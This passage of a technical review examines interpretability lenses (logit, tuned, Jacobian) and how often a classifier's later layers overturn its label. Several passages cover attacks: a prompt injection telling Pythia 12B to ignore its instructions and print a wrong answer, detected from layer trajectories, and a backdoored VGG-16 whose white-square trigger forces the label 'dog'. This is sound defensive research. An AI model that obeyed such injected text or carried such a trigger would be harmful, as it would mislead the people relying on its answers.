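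Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the tuned lens relies on the same directions as the model. They found the directions whose removal most changed the lens's output, then removed the same directions from the model. To remove a direction, they replaced each input's value along it with the average value. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction mattered much to the lens but little to the model. In Pythia 160M, they swapped in the values of ten important directions from another input and compared the changes in the lens's and the model's outputs. The changes agreed more at later layers, and somewhat more for the tuned lens than for the logit lens. These are the strongest results in the paper, because probes usually come with no such test. But they concern average effects on next-token prediction and don't establish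 that a particular label became the highest-scoring one at a particular layer.

The trajectories can also reveal an attack. The researchers gave Pythia 12B nine multiple-choice tasks, with and without a message telling it to ignore its instructions and print a wrong answer. At every layer, they recorded the log-probability of each answer, or the class margin for two-answer tasks such as the SST-2 sentiment test. They then fitted two outlier detectors to normal trajectories only and used them to score new ones. The table gives AUROC for one of the detectors and for a baseline that measures how unusual the vector at a single middle layer is.

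| Task | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Single-layer baseline | Accuracy, normal to attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 72.8% to 31.7% |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 43.5% to 24.7% |
| BoolQ | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 67.1% to 0.0% |
| MC TACO | 0.68 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.40 to 0.06 (F1 score) |
| MNLI | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 54.3% to 0.0% |
| QNLI | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 54.3% to 0.0% |
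| QQP | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 60.7% to 6.5% |
| SciQ | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 95.5% to 62.6% |
| SST-2 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 82.9% to 49.1% |

The tuned lens is far better than the logit lens on several tasks, although the gap is smaller with the other detector. The tuned lens beats the baseline only on ARC-Challenge, so the trajectory seems to add little to the information in a single layer. A detector can also flag a trajectory as unusual even if the leading label never changes.

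In another experiment, Belrose and colleagues define prediction depth as the layer where the top answer flips for the last time. They expected inputs whose answers settled later in Pythia 12B's training to have greater prediction depth. On SST-2, the correlation between the two was 0.555 with the tuned lens and 0.292 with the logit lens. On QQP, where the model judges whether two questions are duplicates, it was 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the logit lens. The tuned lens gave the higher correlation on 8 of 11 tasks. Both readouts were applied to the same model and inputs, so they must have placed the last flip at different layers on many inputs.

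Some late reversals still appear when each layer has a trained readout. Halawi and colleagues used the logit lens to show that a model prompted with incorrect worked examples can be more accurate at an earlier layer than at its output. Belrose and colleagues found the same pattern with the tuned lens in one BLOOM and two GPT-Neo models, where accuracy peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the end.

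Even the trajectory of two labels' scores can contain information that has little to do with the choice between them. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, asked three vision-language models whether an object was in an image and trained probes on the tuned-lens scores for "yes" and "no" at every layer. These trajectories retained much of the information in the residual stream, including details the question hadn't asked about. The final "yes" and "no" logits mainly held information that alters the answer, such as whether noise had corrupted the image. A bump in a tuned-lens margin might therefore reflect a detail, such as an object's material, that has little effect on the final logits.

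### The Jacobian lens

The AI company Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026. Its purpose, as Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) explain in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, is to find concepts that a language model is in a position to put into words. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Here, each entry gives the rate at which one number in the final vector changes when one number in the layer-ℓ vector changes slightly. The lens averages these matrices:

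J(ℓ) = E[ ∂h(final) / ∂h(ℓ) ].

The average covers a thousand text extracts of 128 tokens each. It also covers pairs of positions, because changing the vector at one position affects the final vector there and at every later position. The readout is then

lens(h(ℓ)) = softmax( W · Norm(J(ℓ) · h(ℓ)) ).

Setting J(ℓ) to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. J is the identity at the last layer, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes, so the two readouts agree there. Calculating J(ℓ) requires no training target, but a researcher still has to run many backward passes to get the average.

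This avoids a problem that Gurnee and colleagues found with the tuned lens. They used a prompt whose answer was "red" and which required the model to think of Mars first. The Jacobian lens's top word was "color", then "Mars", then "red", while the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the network. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, offers a plausible explanation. A readout trained to match the output learns what usually follows from a vector, including things later layers have yet to compute. The Jacobian lens uses a derivative, which measures only the effect of a tiny change and so leaves little room for such further processing.

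For a classifier, the tuned lens could therefore show the eventual verdict before the network has computed it, and so hide a late flip. Its early readings may also depend little on the input. Gurnee and colleagues found that in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, almost all of the difference between the tuned lens and the logit lens came from the learned constant, which is the same for every input. In a classifier, a readout like this would mostly reflect how common each label is.

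They also compared the lenses on six kinds of prompt that required a known intermediate concept. The Jacobian lens recovered the concept best on all six, with a small lead over the logit lens on two and a large one on four. Swapping one concept's direction for another's also changed the model's answer more often when the directions came from the Jacobian lens. Barez and colleagues report that the Jacobian lens is most useful in Claude Sonnet 4.5 from roughly 38% to 92% of the network's depth.

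The Jacobian lens agreed least with the model's own next-token prediction, trailing even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues consider this a strength because they want to see intermediate thoughts. The disagreement matters more to someone explaining a verdict, because the lens's top label isn't an estimate of what the classifier will output.

Attempts to reproduce the results have had mixed success. The review's author and two colleagues fitted the lens to Qwen 3.6 27B with 25 extracts. They reproduced the results on multilingual prompts and typos, and counted a third set, on word associations, as a success despite low scores. They could not reproduce the results on poetry and arithmetic, which they say could be due to their own error or a weaker model. On questions needing two facts in sequence, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate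 concept, possibly because their questions were too easy. The review's author still accepts the paper's main claims. A separate reproduction on Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models reports that five of six headline findings held.

In a test on 60 new prompts, the Jacobian lens ranked GPT-2's own top next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. Fitting it on more text didn't help. The conflict with Anthropic's results is smaller than it first appears, because Anthropic also found the lens weakest at next-token agreement, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. It is harder to explain why the Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting tokens up to five places ahead, which it should be good at. The lens may need a larger model, but there is too little evidence to be sure.

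### The Jacobian lens with two labels

For a two-label classifier, the Jacobian lens reduces to one direction per layer. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes out the score of a single token for models that normalise by dividing a vector by its root-mean-square size r and multiplying by learned scales Γ. Subtracting label B's score from label A's gives

m(ℓ) = g(ℓ) · h(ℓ) / r, where g(ℓ) = J(ℓ)ᵀ Γ (w(A) − w(B)).

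Since r is positive and the same for both labels, the sign of g(ℓ) · h(ℓ) decides which label leads. The mean subtraction in layer normalisation is linear, so it can also be folded into g(ℓ). *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) likewise folds the linear parts of the final normalisation into the output matrix. Any constants in the normalisation or head add a fixed amount to the margin, as they do with the logit lens.

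J(ℓ) is an average of derivatives, so g(ℓ) is the average gradient of the final margin (before dividing by r) with respect to the vector at layer ℓ. Calculating g(ℓ) takes one backward pass per input, while the full matrix for a 768-number vector takes 768. Both the layer-ℓ vector and the final vector should come from the class token or, for a prompted model, from the last position of the prompt.

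This restriction may remove much of the method's advantage. According to the review, versions of the lens that use only the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens in Anthropic's tests, and most of the method's gain came from effects on later positions. A classifier that reads its verdict from one position has no later positions to use. Anthropic's researchers still found the single-position version better in earlier layers when they inspected its readings by hand, according to the review.

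The published recipe also needs changing for a classifier whose label flips in the last layer. Anthropic's default for Claude Sonnet 4.5 takes derivatives of the second-to-last layer's output, because including the last layer sometimes made the readings noisier. That default would leave out the layer where the flip happens.

The other problem is the zero point. A first-order approximation of the final margin starts from an average input and adds the effect of departing from it:

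average final margin + g(ℓ) · (h(ℓ) − average h(ℓ)).

The Jacobian lens uses g(ℓ) · h(ℓ) alone, so a score of zero doesn't necessarily mean the labels are tied. Suppose that g(ℓ) · h(ℓ) averages 2.0 over many reviews at layer 6, while their final margins, before normalisation, average 0. A review that scores 1.4 leans "positive" under the lens, but it is 0.6 below average, so the approximation gives −0.6, which is "negative". Subtracting the averages takes almost no compute and seems essential before counting flips.

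*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) connects the averaged Jacobian to the best linear readout and works out how they differ when a layer's vectors are non-Gaussian. If the vectors were Gaussian (bell-curve), the average gradient would equal the slope of a least-squares probe fitted to the final margin, and there would be little reason to prefer either. But a good classifier may push its inputs into two separate clumps. If small changes within a clump hardly affect the margin, the average gradient will depend mostly on the inputs between the clumps, whereas the least-squares slope will mostly follow the line joining the clumps.

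No study of a trained classification head appears to have tested any of this. The nearest result comes from *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), which connects an image encoder to a language model with 743 billion parameters. In a photograph of a dog on grass, the logit lens showed "dog" as the leading word for the dog patches only from the middle layers. Under a Jacobian lens, those patches read as "dog" from layer 12, while the grass patches still read as "grass". Changing the readout therefore changed the layer at which the right word began to lead. However, these were readings of single patches, and the model was not giving a verdict. *Silent Dissent* (2026) applies both lenses to language models that switch to a majority's answer, and measures whether their original premise still ranks highly among all tokens. *JLD* (2026) fits a related lens to the vision encoder DINOv2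 without labels, to measure how similar two images look.

The table sets out what a flip would mean under each of the four readouts, with separate rows for a probe's two possible targets.

| Readout | Trained part | Target | Meaning of a flip between layer ℓ and the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | None | None | The head would have chosen another label if the later blocks had added nothing |
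| Per-layer probe, true labels | One set of weights and a constant per layer | The correct labels | Linear evidence about the truth at layer ℓ favoured a label other than the verdict |
| Per-layer probe, verdicts | One set of weights and a constant per layer | The classifier's own verdicts | Inputs with similar vectors at layer ℓ usually get another verdict |
| Tuned lens | An affine map per layer | The model's final probabilities | The lens's best prediction of the output from layer ℓ favoured another label |
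| Jacobian lens | None; the map is an averaged derivative | None | The vector at layer ℓ points in a direction that, on average over inputs, pushes the output towards another label |

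## How often do later layers overturn the label in classifiers with a trained head?

The best-known figure comes from *Shallow-Deep Networks* (Kaya, Hong and Dumitras, 2019), which reports that up to half of the inputs a classifier gets wrong had the correct label at some earlier layer. The paper studied convolutional networks, older image classifiers that use stacks of small filters instead of attention. The figure is easy to misread because it leaves out the wrong labels that later layers correct and grows with the number of layers researchers inspect. For transformers with a trained head, published work reports accuracy at various layers but apparently not how many inputs change label.

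### Overthinking in convolutional networks

Kaya and colleagues attached six small classifiers inside each network, at roughly 15%, 30%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90% of its computation. Each internal classifier pools the layer's output to shrink it, then applies one linear layer, so it is much like a per-layer probe trained on the true labels. In the version most relevant here, they froze the network and trained only the internal classifiers, so the network's verdicts didn't change.

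In their terms, a network "overthinks" an image if any internal classifier gets it right. This includes images that the network also gets right at the end, where the remaining layers only waste computation. Overthinking is destructive if an internal classifier is right and the final verdict is wrong. Later papers often use the word more narrowly. *A Survey on Dynamic Neural Networks for Natural Language Processing* (2022) describes overthinking as a possible fall in performance at a later layer, and Halawi and colleagues use it in a similar way for prompted models. A network can overthink destructively without any such fall, since it can switch from the right label to a wrong one on many images while its accuracy rises at every layer.

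The main case is VGG-16, a 16-layer network, tested on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and 10,000 validation images. The network classified 59% of the images correctly. On another 16%, its final verdict was wrong but at least one internal classifier was right. Kaya and colleagues add the two figures to get a "cumulative accuracy" of 75%. The 16% amounts to 39% of the network's errors. The highest share they found across four architectures and three datasets was about 50%.

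Their figures also allow a count in the other direction, at least for the first internal classifier. It classified 24% of the images correctly. The final output was wrong on 3% of all images that this classifier had got right, so both were right on 21%.

| | Right at the end | Wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Right at the first internal classifier | 21% | 3% |
| Wrong at the first internal classifier | 38% | 38% |

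After the first internal classifier, the network corrected about 12 times as many labels as it made wrong. The ratio is so high partly because that classifier is weak. The sixth internal classifier was 59.3% accurate and the final verdict was 58.6% accurate, so the layers after the sixth made slightly more labels wrong than they corrected.

The lost labels are hard to recover in practice because nobody knows in advance which internal classifier to trust. Kaya and colleagues tried stopping at the first one whose top probability passed a threshold. With the frozen VGG-16, this raised accuracy to 60.4% at best, recovering less than 2 of the 16 points. One reason is that the lost labels tended to have low probabilities. Correct internal predictions averaged about 0.3 on images that the network later got wrong and about 0.6 on the others.

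### A backdoor and a confusion score

The same paper contains a much clearer late change of label. Kaya and colleagues took a VGG-16 with a backdoor, meaning that a malicious trainer had taught it to answer "dog" whenever a small white square appeared in the bottom right corner. The network classified images from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes. Its accuracy was 92% on clean images and 12% on images with the square, and it called 98% of the latter dogs. (A tenth of CIFAR-10 images really are dogs, which probably accounts for most of the 12%.)

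On images with the square, the fourth internal classifier was right 87% of the time, the fifth 76% and the sixth 38%. The final verdict was right only 12% of the time, so at least 75% of the images must have gone from right to wrong after the fourth internal classifier. Stopping early, with a threshold of 0.8, raised accuracy to 84% and cut the share of images called dogs from 98% to 17%.

This is stronger evidence than the counts on ordinary images because the change is large and its cause is known. The exact depth is less certain. If the internal classifiers were trained only on clean images, they were not trained to respond to the square, so earlier layers may already have encoded it without affecting those classifiers' outputs.

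Kaya and colleagues also built a score to detect likely errors. For each internal classifier i, they add up the absolute differences between its class probabilities p(i) and the final ones, and then sum over all six:

confusion = Σ ‖p(final) − p(i)‖₁.

They normalise the result by the mean and standard deviation over the training images. For VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet, the average score was −0.29 for correct verdicts and 0.71 for wrong ones. Only 5.5% of the errors scored lower than the average correct verdict. The network's confidence detected errors less reliably, since 24% of the errors had higher confidence than the average correct verdict.

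The confusion score can be high without a flip. In a two-label task, raising the predicted label's probability from 0.60 to 0.95 adds 0.7 to the score, while raising the other label's probability from 0.45 to 0.55, which flips the prediction, adds only 0.2. The score also rises when later layers correct a label. It is useful for finding images to inspect, but it doesn't measure how often labels changed.

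### Fine-tuned BERT models

Most of the evidence from text transformers comes from research on early exit, which saves computation by attaching a classifier to each layer and stopping once a prediction seems reliable. *BERT Loses Patience* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2020) applied this to BERT and to ALBERT, a smaller variant that shares weights between layers. On MRPC, a test of whether two sentences are paraphrases, ALBERT's error rate rose after layer 10 of 12 even though its predictions kept getting more confident.

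Zhou and colleagues treat the rise in the error rate as overthinking in Kaya's sense, but the rise is a net change. A rise of one percentage point could mean that 1% of inputs went from right to wrong, or that 6% did while 5% went from wrong to right.

Zhou and colleagues' method stops when the predicted label has stayed the same for a set number of layers, which they call the patience. With a patience of 6, ALBERT's average score on the test sets of GLUE, a collection of language tasks, rose from 80.4 to 80.9. BERT's scores fell slightly on the development sets, from 92.1 to 92.0 on the SST-2 sentiment task and from 84.5 to 83.6 on MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. Zhou and colleagues suspect that BERT's middle layers perform worse because pre-training never connected them to an output layer. They also acknowledge that ALBERT's gain may come partly from requiring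 several classifiers to agree rather than from avoiding late mistakes.

*BERT Loses Patience* (2020) also proves that patience can raise accuracy, but the proof assumes that errors at different layers are independent. The paper's NeurIPS meta-review calls this assumption unrealistic and adds that several reviewers were unconvinced by the discussion of overthinking. The objection to independence seems right, because each layer starts from the previous layer's output. It may also help explain why the best patience was around 3 in a simulation with independent errors but 6 or 7 in the real models. Zhou and colleagues attribute this gap to the simulation giving every layer the same accuracy. Shared mistakes would have a similar effect, since neighbouring layers that make the same mistake agree with each other.

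*Beyond Greedy Exits* (Bajpai and Hanawal, 2025) reports changes in the opposite direction in BERT-large, which has 24 layers. The task was QNLI, in which the model judges whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. In the first three layers, the probability of the true label was mostly around 0.5. At layer 4, the classifier gave the true label a probability below 0.3, and therefore the wrong label a probability above 0.7, for about 12% of inputs.

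The full model's accuracy on QNLI was 92.0%, so it got 8% wrong. If that figure also holds for the network with the extra classifiers, later layers must have corrected at least a third of the confident mistakes at layer 4, which is 4% of all inputs. The share could be much higher. The published plot covers only the first 12 layers and shows distributions rather than individual inputs, so it can't show when the corrections happened.

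He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Prediction Certainty Estimation for Reliable Early Exiting via Null Space Projection*, measured both kinds of mistake that a stopping rule can make. The premature exiting rate is the share of wrong early predictions at which the rule stops, and the delayed exiting rate is the share of correct early predictions at which it continues. In BERT-base on SST-2 and QNLI, logit-based rules had a much higher premature rate than delayed rate when they cut the number of layers used to a quarter, so early classifiers often assigned high confidence to wrong labels.

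Across six GLUE tasks, every stopping rule with a reported average scored below the full BERT-base model's 82.5, with averages from 78.2 to 82.4. This suggests that BERT's later layers usually correct more labels than they make wrong. But Bajpai and Hanawal's rule beat the full BERT-large by 0.2 to 0.6 points on six tasks, which they attribute to overthinking. Such small gains could also come from training the network together with its extra classifiers, which changes the network.

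Li and Zhu (2026), in *ACL*, mainly use a method closer to reading an ordinary classifier. They fine-tune BERT with its final head, then freeze both and train classifiers on the earlier layers. On QNLI, accuracy was 88.5% at layer 6 and 89.7% at the final layer. Between those layers, anywhere from 1.2% of inputs (if every change was a correction) to 21.8% (if no input was misclassified at both layers) could have changed label.

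The result also depends on the design of the early classifiers. Li and Zhu found that classifiers with an added attention layer were significantly more accurate than plain linear ones at intermediate layers of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT. A label that seems to be corrected late under a linear classifier may therefore already be correct much earlier under a more flexible one. Li and Zhu also trained their early classifiers on the final head's outputs, which probably makes these classifiers agree with the verdict more often.

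### A vision transformer under blur and noise

Gao and colleagues avoid this dependence on newly trained classifiers by applying ViT-B/16's own head to each of its layers. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on 10,000 corrupted images for each of three strengths of blur and three of noise, then tested the copies on 1,000 new corrupted images. The table gives the results on blurred images.

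| Model | Correct class ranked first | Correct class in the top 5 | Correct class in the top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.9% | 86.0% | 90.3% |
| Tuned on weakest blur | 72.5% | 90.5% | 94.1% |
| Tuned on medium blur | 74.4% | 92.2% | 95.3% |
| Tuned on strongest blur | 75.3% | 92.9% | 95.4% |

Tuning on the strongest blur raised accuracy by 10.4 points, so the verdict must have changed between runs on at least 104 of the 1,000 images. Top-10 accuracy rose by only 5.1 points, so much of the gain probably came from reordering classes that already ranked near the top. Tuning on blur made little or no difference on noisy images, and vice versa.

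The layer curves show the average probability of the correct class. All the models began at about the same level, and those tuned on the strongest corruption tended to rise above the others in the middle to late layers. Gao and colleagues suggest that whatever improved accuracy may be in those layers, but say this needs more investigation. The curves can't show how often the leading class changed, because the average also rises when the correct class is already leading and becomes more probable.

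The measurement of when the correct class first took the lead includes only images on which it led at some layer, so each model has its own set of images. The tuned model's set may include hard images on which the correct class never led in the original model. If the correct class takes the lead late on those images, the comparison understates how much earlier it does so on the rest in the tuned model. The comparison could also overstate the difference, since either set may include images on which the correct class led briefly and then lost. Comparing only images that both models finally classify correctly would remove much of this problem.

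The paper reports no flip rates, although readers could have calculated one if it had given the size of each set. For example, if the correct class led at some layer on 80% of images (an invented figure) and the final accuracy was 75%, then 5% of images had the correct label at some layer and lost it. Kaya and colleagues do the same subtraction with their cumulative accuracy, and both calculations have the same weakness.

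### The problem with counting any layer

A count of errors that were "correct at some layer" can only rise as researchers inspect more layers. A single correct reading is enough, however brief or narrow its lead. Suppose that the readings on a misclassified input were independent random guesses among K labels. After n readings, the chance that at least one is correct is

1 − (1 − 1/K)ⁿ.

| Layers read | 2 labels | 10 labels | 200 labels |
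|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 10.0% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 27.1% | 1.5% |
| 6 | 98.4% | 46.9% | 3.0% |
| 12 | 99.98% | 71.8% | 5.8% |

With two labels, guessing by coin flip at each of six layers gives the correct label at least once 98.4% of the time. A study of a safety filter could therefore report that nearly all the filter's errors were "correct at some layer" even if the layer readings contained no information.

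The problem also affects Kaya and colleagues' headline figure. The high shares seem to come from CIFAR-10, where cumulative accuracy was 4 points above final accuracy and the networks' error rates ranged from 5.9% to 9.2%. The gap is roughly half of the errors, and six random guesses among ten classes would include the correct one 46.9% of the time. The internal classifiers were not guessing at random, since many were highly accurate. But the count alone doesn't show whether the network overturned an early judgement or the internal classifiers gave scattered readings on images that were difficult throughout.

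The Tiny ImageNet result is harder to explain by chance. If the internal classifiers guessed randomly among the 200 classes, at least one would be right for only 3% of errors, compared with the 39% observed for VGG-16. The internal classifiers also largely failed on the same images. If their errors were independent, the accuracies in the paper would imply a cumulative accuracy of about 97%, even without the second and fifth classifiers, but the actual figure was 75%.

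In a transformer, the class token's reading from before the first layer is the same for every input, so including it inflates the count even further. If that reading is "benign", every benign comment that the classifier ends up calling toxic will count as correct at some layer.

### Better measures of how often labels change

The simplest improvement is to choose a layer ℓ in advance and report changes in both directions between that layer and the verdict:

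- corrected(ℓ) = the share of inputs that are wrong at layer ℓ and right at the end
- lost(ℓ) = the share of inputs that are right at layer ℓ and wrong at the end

The difference between them is the change in accuracy:

accuracy(L) − accuracy(ℓ) = corrected(ℓ) − lost(ℓ).

With two labels, the two shares add up to the fraction of inputs whose label at layer ℓ differs from the verdict. With more labels, some inputs also move from one wrong label to another, and these need a separate count. Repeating the calculation at every layer gives two curves, and including more layers doesn't inflate either one.

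The overturn rate also depends on the denominator. In VGG-16, the 3% of images that were right at the first internal classifier and wrong at the end made up about 7% of all final errors and about 12% of the images the first internal classifier got right. The 7% figure is more useful for explaining the network's mistakes, and the 12% figure for deciding whether to trust an early prediction.

For a single input, the most useful number is the last layer at which the label changed. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur introduced this measure as prediction depth in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (2021), and Belrose and colleagues later used it. It can be read from Zhou and colleagues' patience counter with almost no extra computation. The counter goes up by one whenever the label matches the previous layer's and resets to zero when it doesn't. If an L-layer model runs to the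 end without stopping early and the counter finishes at c, the label last changed at layer L − c. For example, a 12-layer model that finishes with a count of 2 last changed its label at layer 10.

Reports of the layer where the label changes should also include the size of the lead that was overturned. The next table shows three invented, benign comments that a six-layer classifier wrongly labels toxic. Positive margins favour "toxic".

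| Comment | Margin after layers 1 to 6 | Last change | Largest earlier lead for "benign" | Longest run of "benign" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.1, +0.4, +0.9, +1.2, +1.4, +1.6 | Layer 2 | 0.1 | 1 layer |
| B | −0.6, −1.1, −1.6, −1.9, −1.2, +0.5 | Layer 6 | 1.9 | 5 layers |
| C | +0.2, −0.1, +0.1, −0.2, −0.1, +0.2 | Layer 6 | 0.2 | 2 layers |

All three were "correct at some layer", but only B had a clear, lasting lead for the correct label that later layers overturned. In A, the correct label led only at the first layer, and narrowly. C was close throughout, and its last change, at layer 6, may mean very little.

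Requiring the correct label to lead for at least two consecutive layers would exclude A. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) uses a similar rule for language models that write out their reasoning, but checks the answer at points along the text instead of at layers. It sorts results into four groups by whether the model was right at an early checkpoint and whether it was right at the end. Because a single forced answer is noisy, a stricter version requires the same correct answer at two consecutive checkpoints. This rule isn't strict enough by itself for layers, because neighbouring layers share most of their contents and comment C would still pass. Adding a minimum margin would exclude C too.

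Margins from separately trained classifiers may be on different scales, so a lead of 1.9 at layer 4 isn't necessarily stronger than a lead of 1.2 at layer 5. It is safer to convert each margin to a probability and check on new inputs that predictions made with a probability of 0.9 are right about 90% of the time. Small test sets also make it hard to compare models. If 30 of 1,000 test images (3%) lose the correct label, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 4%, so a difference of half a percentage point between two models would be too small to interpret.

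## When do prompted language models settle on a label, and why do some change it late?

A prompted language model's verdict comes from its ordinary next-token head, and worked examples in the prompt may push it towards one answer. In multiple-choice tests, the letter the model finally chooses often becomes the top-ranked option abruptly, between about 55% and 80% of the way through the network. Some models change their answer late in the network, and the best evidence comes from prompts whose worked examples have wrong labels.

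### The Hard Decision Layer

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, applied the logit lens to four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They drew 100 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets and gave every question four options. CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge, QASC requires combining facts, and MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA contain harder academic questions. At each layer, they read the logits of the letters A to D at the last position of the prompt.

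They then ranked the four letters at each layer, with 1 for the highest logit, and followed the letter that became the verdict. Write R(ℓ) for that letter's average rank over the 100 questions. The hard decision layer is the layer with the largest drop in R, so it maximises

R(ℓ−1) − R(ℓ).

The formula printed in the paper has the opposite sign, R(ℓ) − R(ℓ−1), which would select the layer where the eventual answer falls the most. The published results match the verbal definition, so this is probably a misprint.

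| Model | Dataset | Hard decision layer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Final accuracy | Average rank of the eventual answer, one layer before and at the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | CommonsenseQA | 25 of 36 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 2.42, 1.01 |
| Qwen3-4B | SuperGPQA | 25 of 36 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 2.22, 1.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CommonsenseQA | 18 of 32 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 2.54, 1.52 |
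| Llama-3.1-8B | SuperGPQA | 23 of 32 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 2.11, 1.58 |
| Granite-3.3-2B | CommonsenseQA | 32 of 40 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 2.45, 1.73 |
| Granite-3.3-2B | SuperGPQA | 33 of 40 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 2.12, 1.74 |
| Mistral-7B | CommonsenseQA | 20 of 32 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 1.97, 1.36 |
| Mistral-7B | SuperGPQA | 20 of 32 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 2.08, 1.50 |

Qwen on CommonsenseQA is the clearest case. Its accuracy rises from 0.26, about chance for four options, to 0.87, and ends at 0.86. The eventual answer's average rank over 100 questions is 1.01, which means it ranked second on one question and first on the other 99, so almost nothing flipped after layer 25 in this test.

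The name "hard decision" suits Llama less well. On MMLU-Pro, the eventual answer still had an average rank of 1.97 at layer 18. No letter can rank below fourth, so a different letter must have ranked first on at least 33 of the 100 questions. Llama's accuracy rose by another 17 points on CommonsenseQA and 15 on QASC by the final layer, so its later layers corrected many answers.

Llama on SuperGPQA is the only one of the 16 combinations with a sizeable late fall in accuracy, from 0.41 to 0.32. The ranks imply that the leading letter changed after layer 23 on at least 20 questions. If 15 answers went from right to wrong and 6 from wrong to right, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. When Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal fine-tuned the model, the fall disappeared and accuracy rose from 0.31 to 0.40. This seems too little evidence to conclude that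 Llama overturns correct answers on hard questions. It is also unclear what the accuracy figures measure, because one caption describes them as averages over all layers before and after the jump, and another describes them as readings from single layers.

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal claim that the hard decision layer is fixed for each model and that fine-tuning doesn't move it. This is mostly true, as the jump is at the model's usual layer in 14 of the 16 combinations. But on SuperGPQA the jump moved from layer 32 to 33 in Granite and from layer 18 to 23 in Llama, and fine-tuning moved Llama's back to 18. Using three or five options instead of four made no difference in the two models they tested. They also suggest that larger models settle earlier, but four models from four developers are too few to separate the effect of size from the models' other differences.

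### Is a sudden jump a sudden decision?

The jump is measured only from the option letters at one position. The network may have computed its answer earlier and stored it in directions the output head doesn't read (a readout mismatch) or at another position in the prompt.

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, found evidence for the second possibility in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B. They trained probes to identify the winning option in school science questions. The probes could identify it in the middle layers at the line break after the last option, but at the tokens just before the answer they could do so reliably only in later layers.

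They then shuffled the letters but kept the options in the same order, so the second option might now be labeled D. Without retraining, the probes at the line break still found the position of the winning option but could no longer identify its letter. The probes near the answer found the letter in late layers, but not the position. Wong and colleagues conclude that the models first select an option and then look up its letter. If Qwen3-4B works the same way, the jump at layer 25 could be the model looking up the letter of an option it has already selected.

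The probes don't prove that the network uses the early choice, and activation patching gave mixed results. In one test, Wong and colleagues replaced only the directions used by the winner probes. This had a negligible effect on the answer at the line break after the last option, but a large effect at the final token. In another test, they copied whole vectors at the line breaks after individual options, matching options by their text. This recovered between 70% and 102% of the difference in the answer's logit. So the vectors at the ends of the options do affect the answer, but they contain much more than a choice of winner.

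The apparent onset can also shift by many layers depending on the readout method. *MicroLens* (2026) compares two lenses on questions that need an intermediate fact. That fact was readable from layer 7 with the Jacobian lens, but only from layer 22 with the logit lens. Although this result concerns an intermediate fact rather than a label, it is a good reason not to assume that the model settles on a label at the layer where the readout jumps.

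### Wrong examples and the heads that copy them

In 2023, Halawi and colleagues published the first detailed account of late label changes in prompted classifiers. They gave 11 language models prompts with up to 40 worked examples from 14 text-classification datasets. In one version, all the example labels were correct. In another, they shifted the labels so that every example of a class had the same wrong label, such as "business" for all sports stories and "science" for all business stories.

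In the early layers, accuracy was similar whether the prompt's examples were correct or wrong. The two accuracies then diverged at the "critical layer", where the gap between them first reaches half its final size. For GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, this happened between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. After that, accuracy tended to rise with correct examples and fall with wrong ones. Using only GPT-J's first 16 layers gave better accuracy than using the whole model on all but one dataset. Llama-2-7B was more accurate at layer 19 than at its output on all 14 datasets.

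With 40 examples, wrong labels lowered GPT-J's final accuracy by 28 percentage points compared with correct ones, and random labels lowered it by 15. The model was copying the examples rather than making random errors. On tasks with more than two labels, it chose the particular wrong label the examples had taught about twice as often as it did with no examples.

Halawi and colleagues then set the outputs of different late components to zero to find which ones were responsible. The table gives average accuracy with wrong examples, in percent, with standard errors of about 1.5 points.

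| Model | Full model | Without late attention | Without late MLPs | Without late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.6 | 38.0 | 47.7 |
| GPT2-XL | 42.0 | 46.1 | 42.9 | 44.6 |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 44.4 | 44.8 | 46.1 |

In GPT-J, removing late attention recovered almost as much accuracy as removing the late layers entirely, while removing the MLPs did very little. This makes sense if the model copies labels, because only attention can bring information from earlier examples to the last position. The same test found no clear effect in GPT-NeoX.

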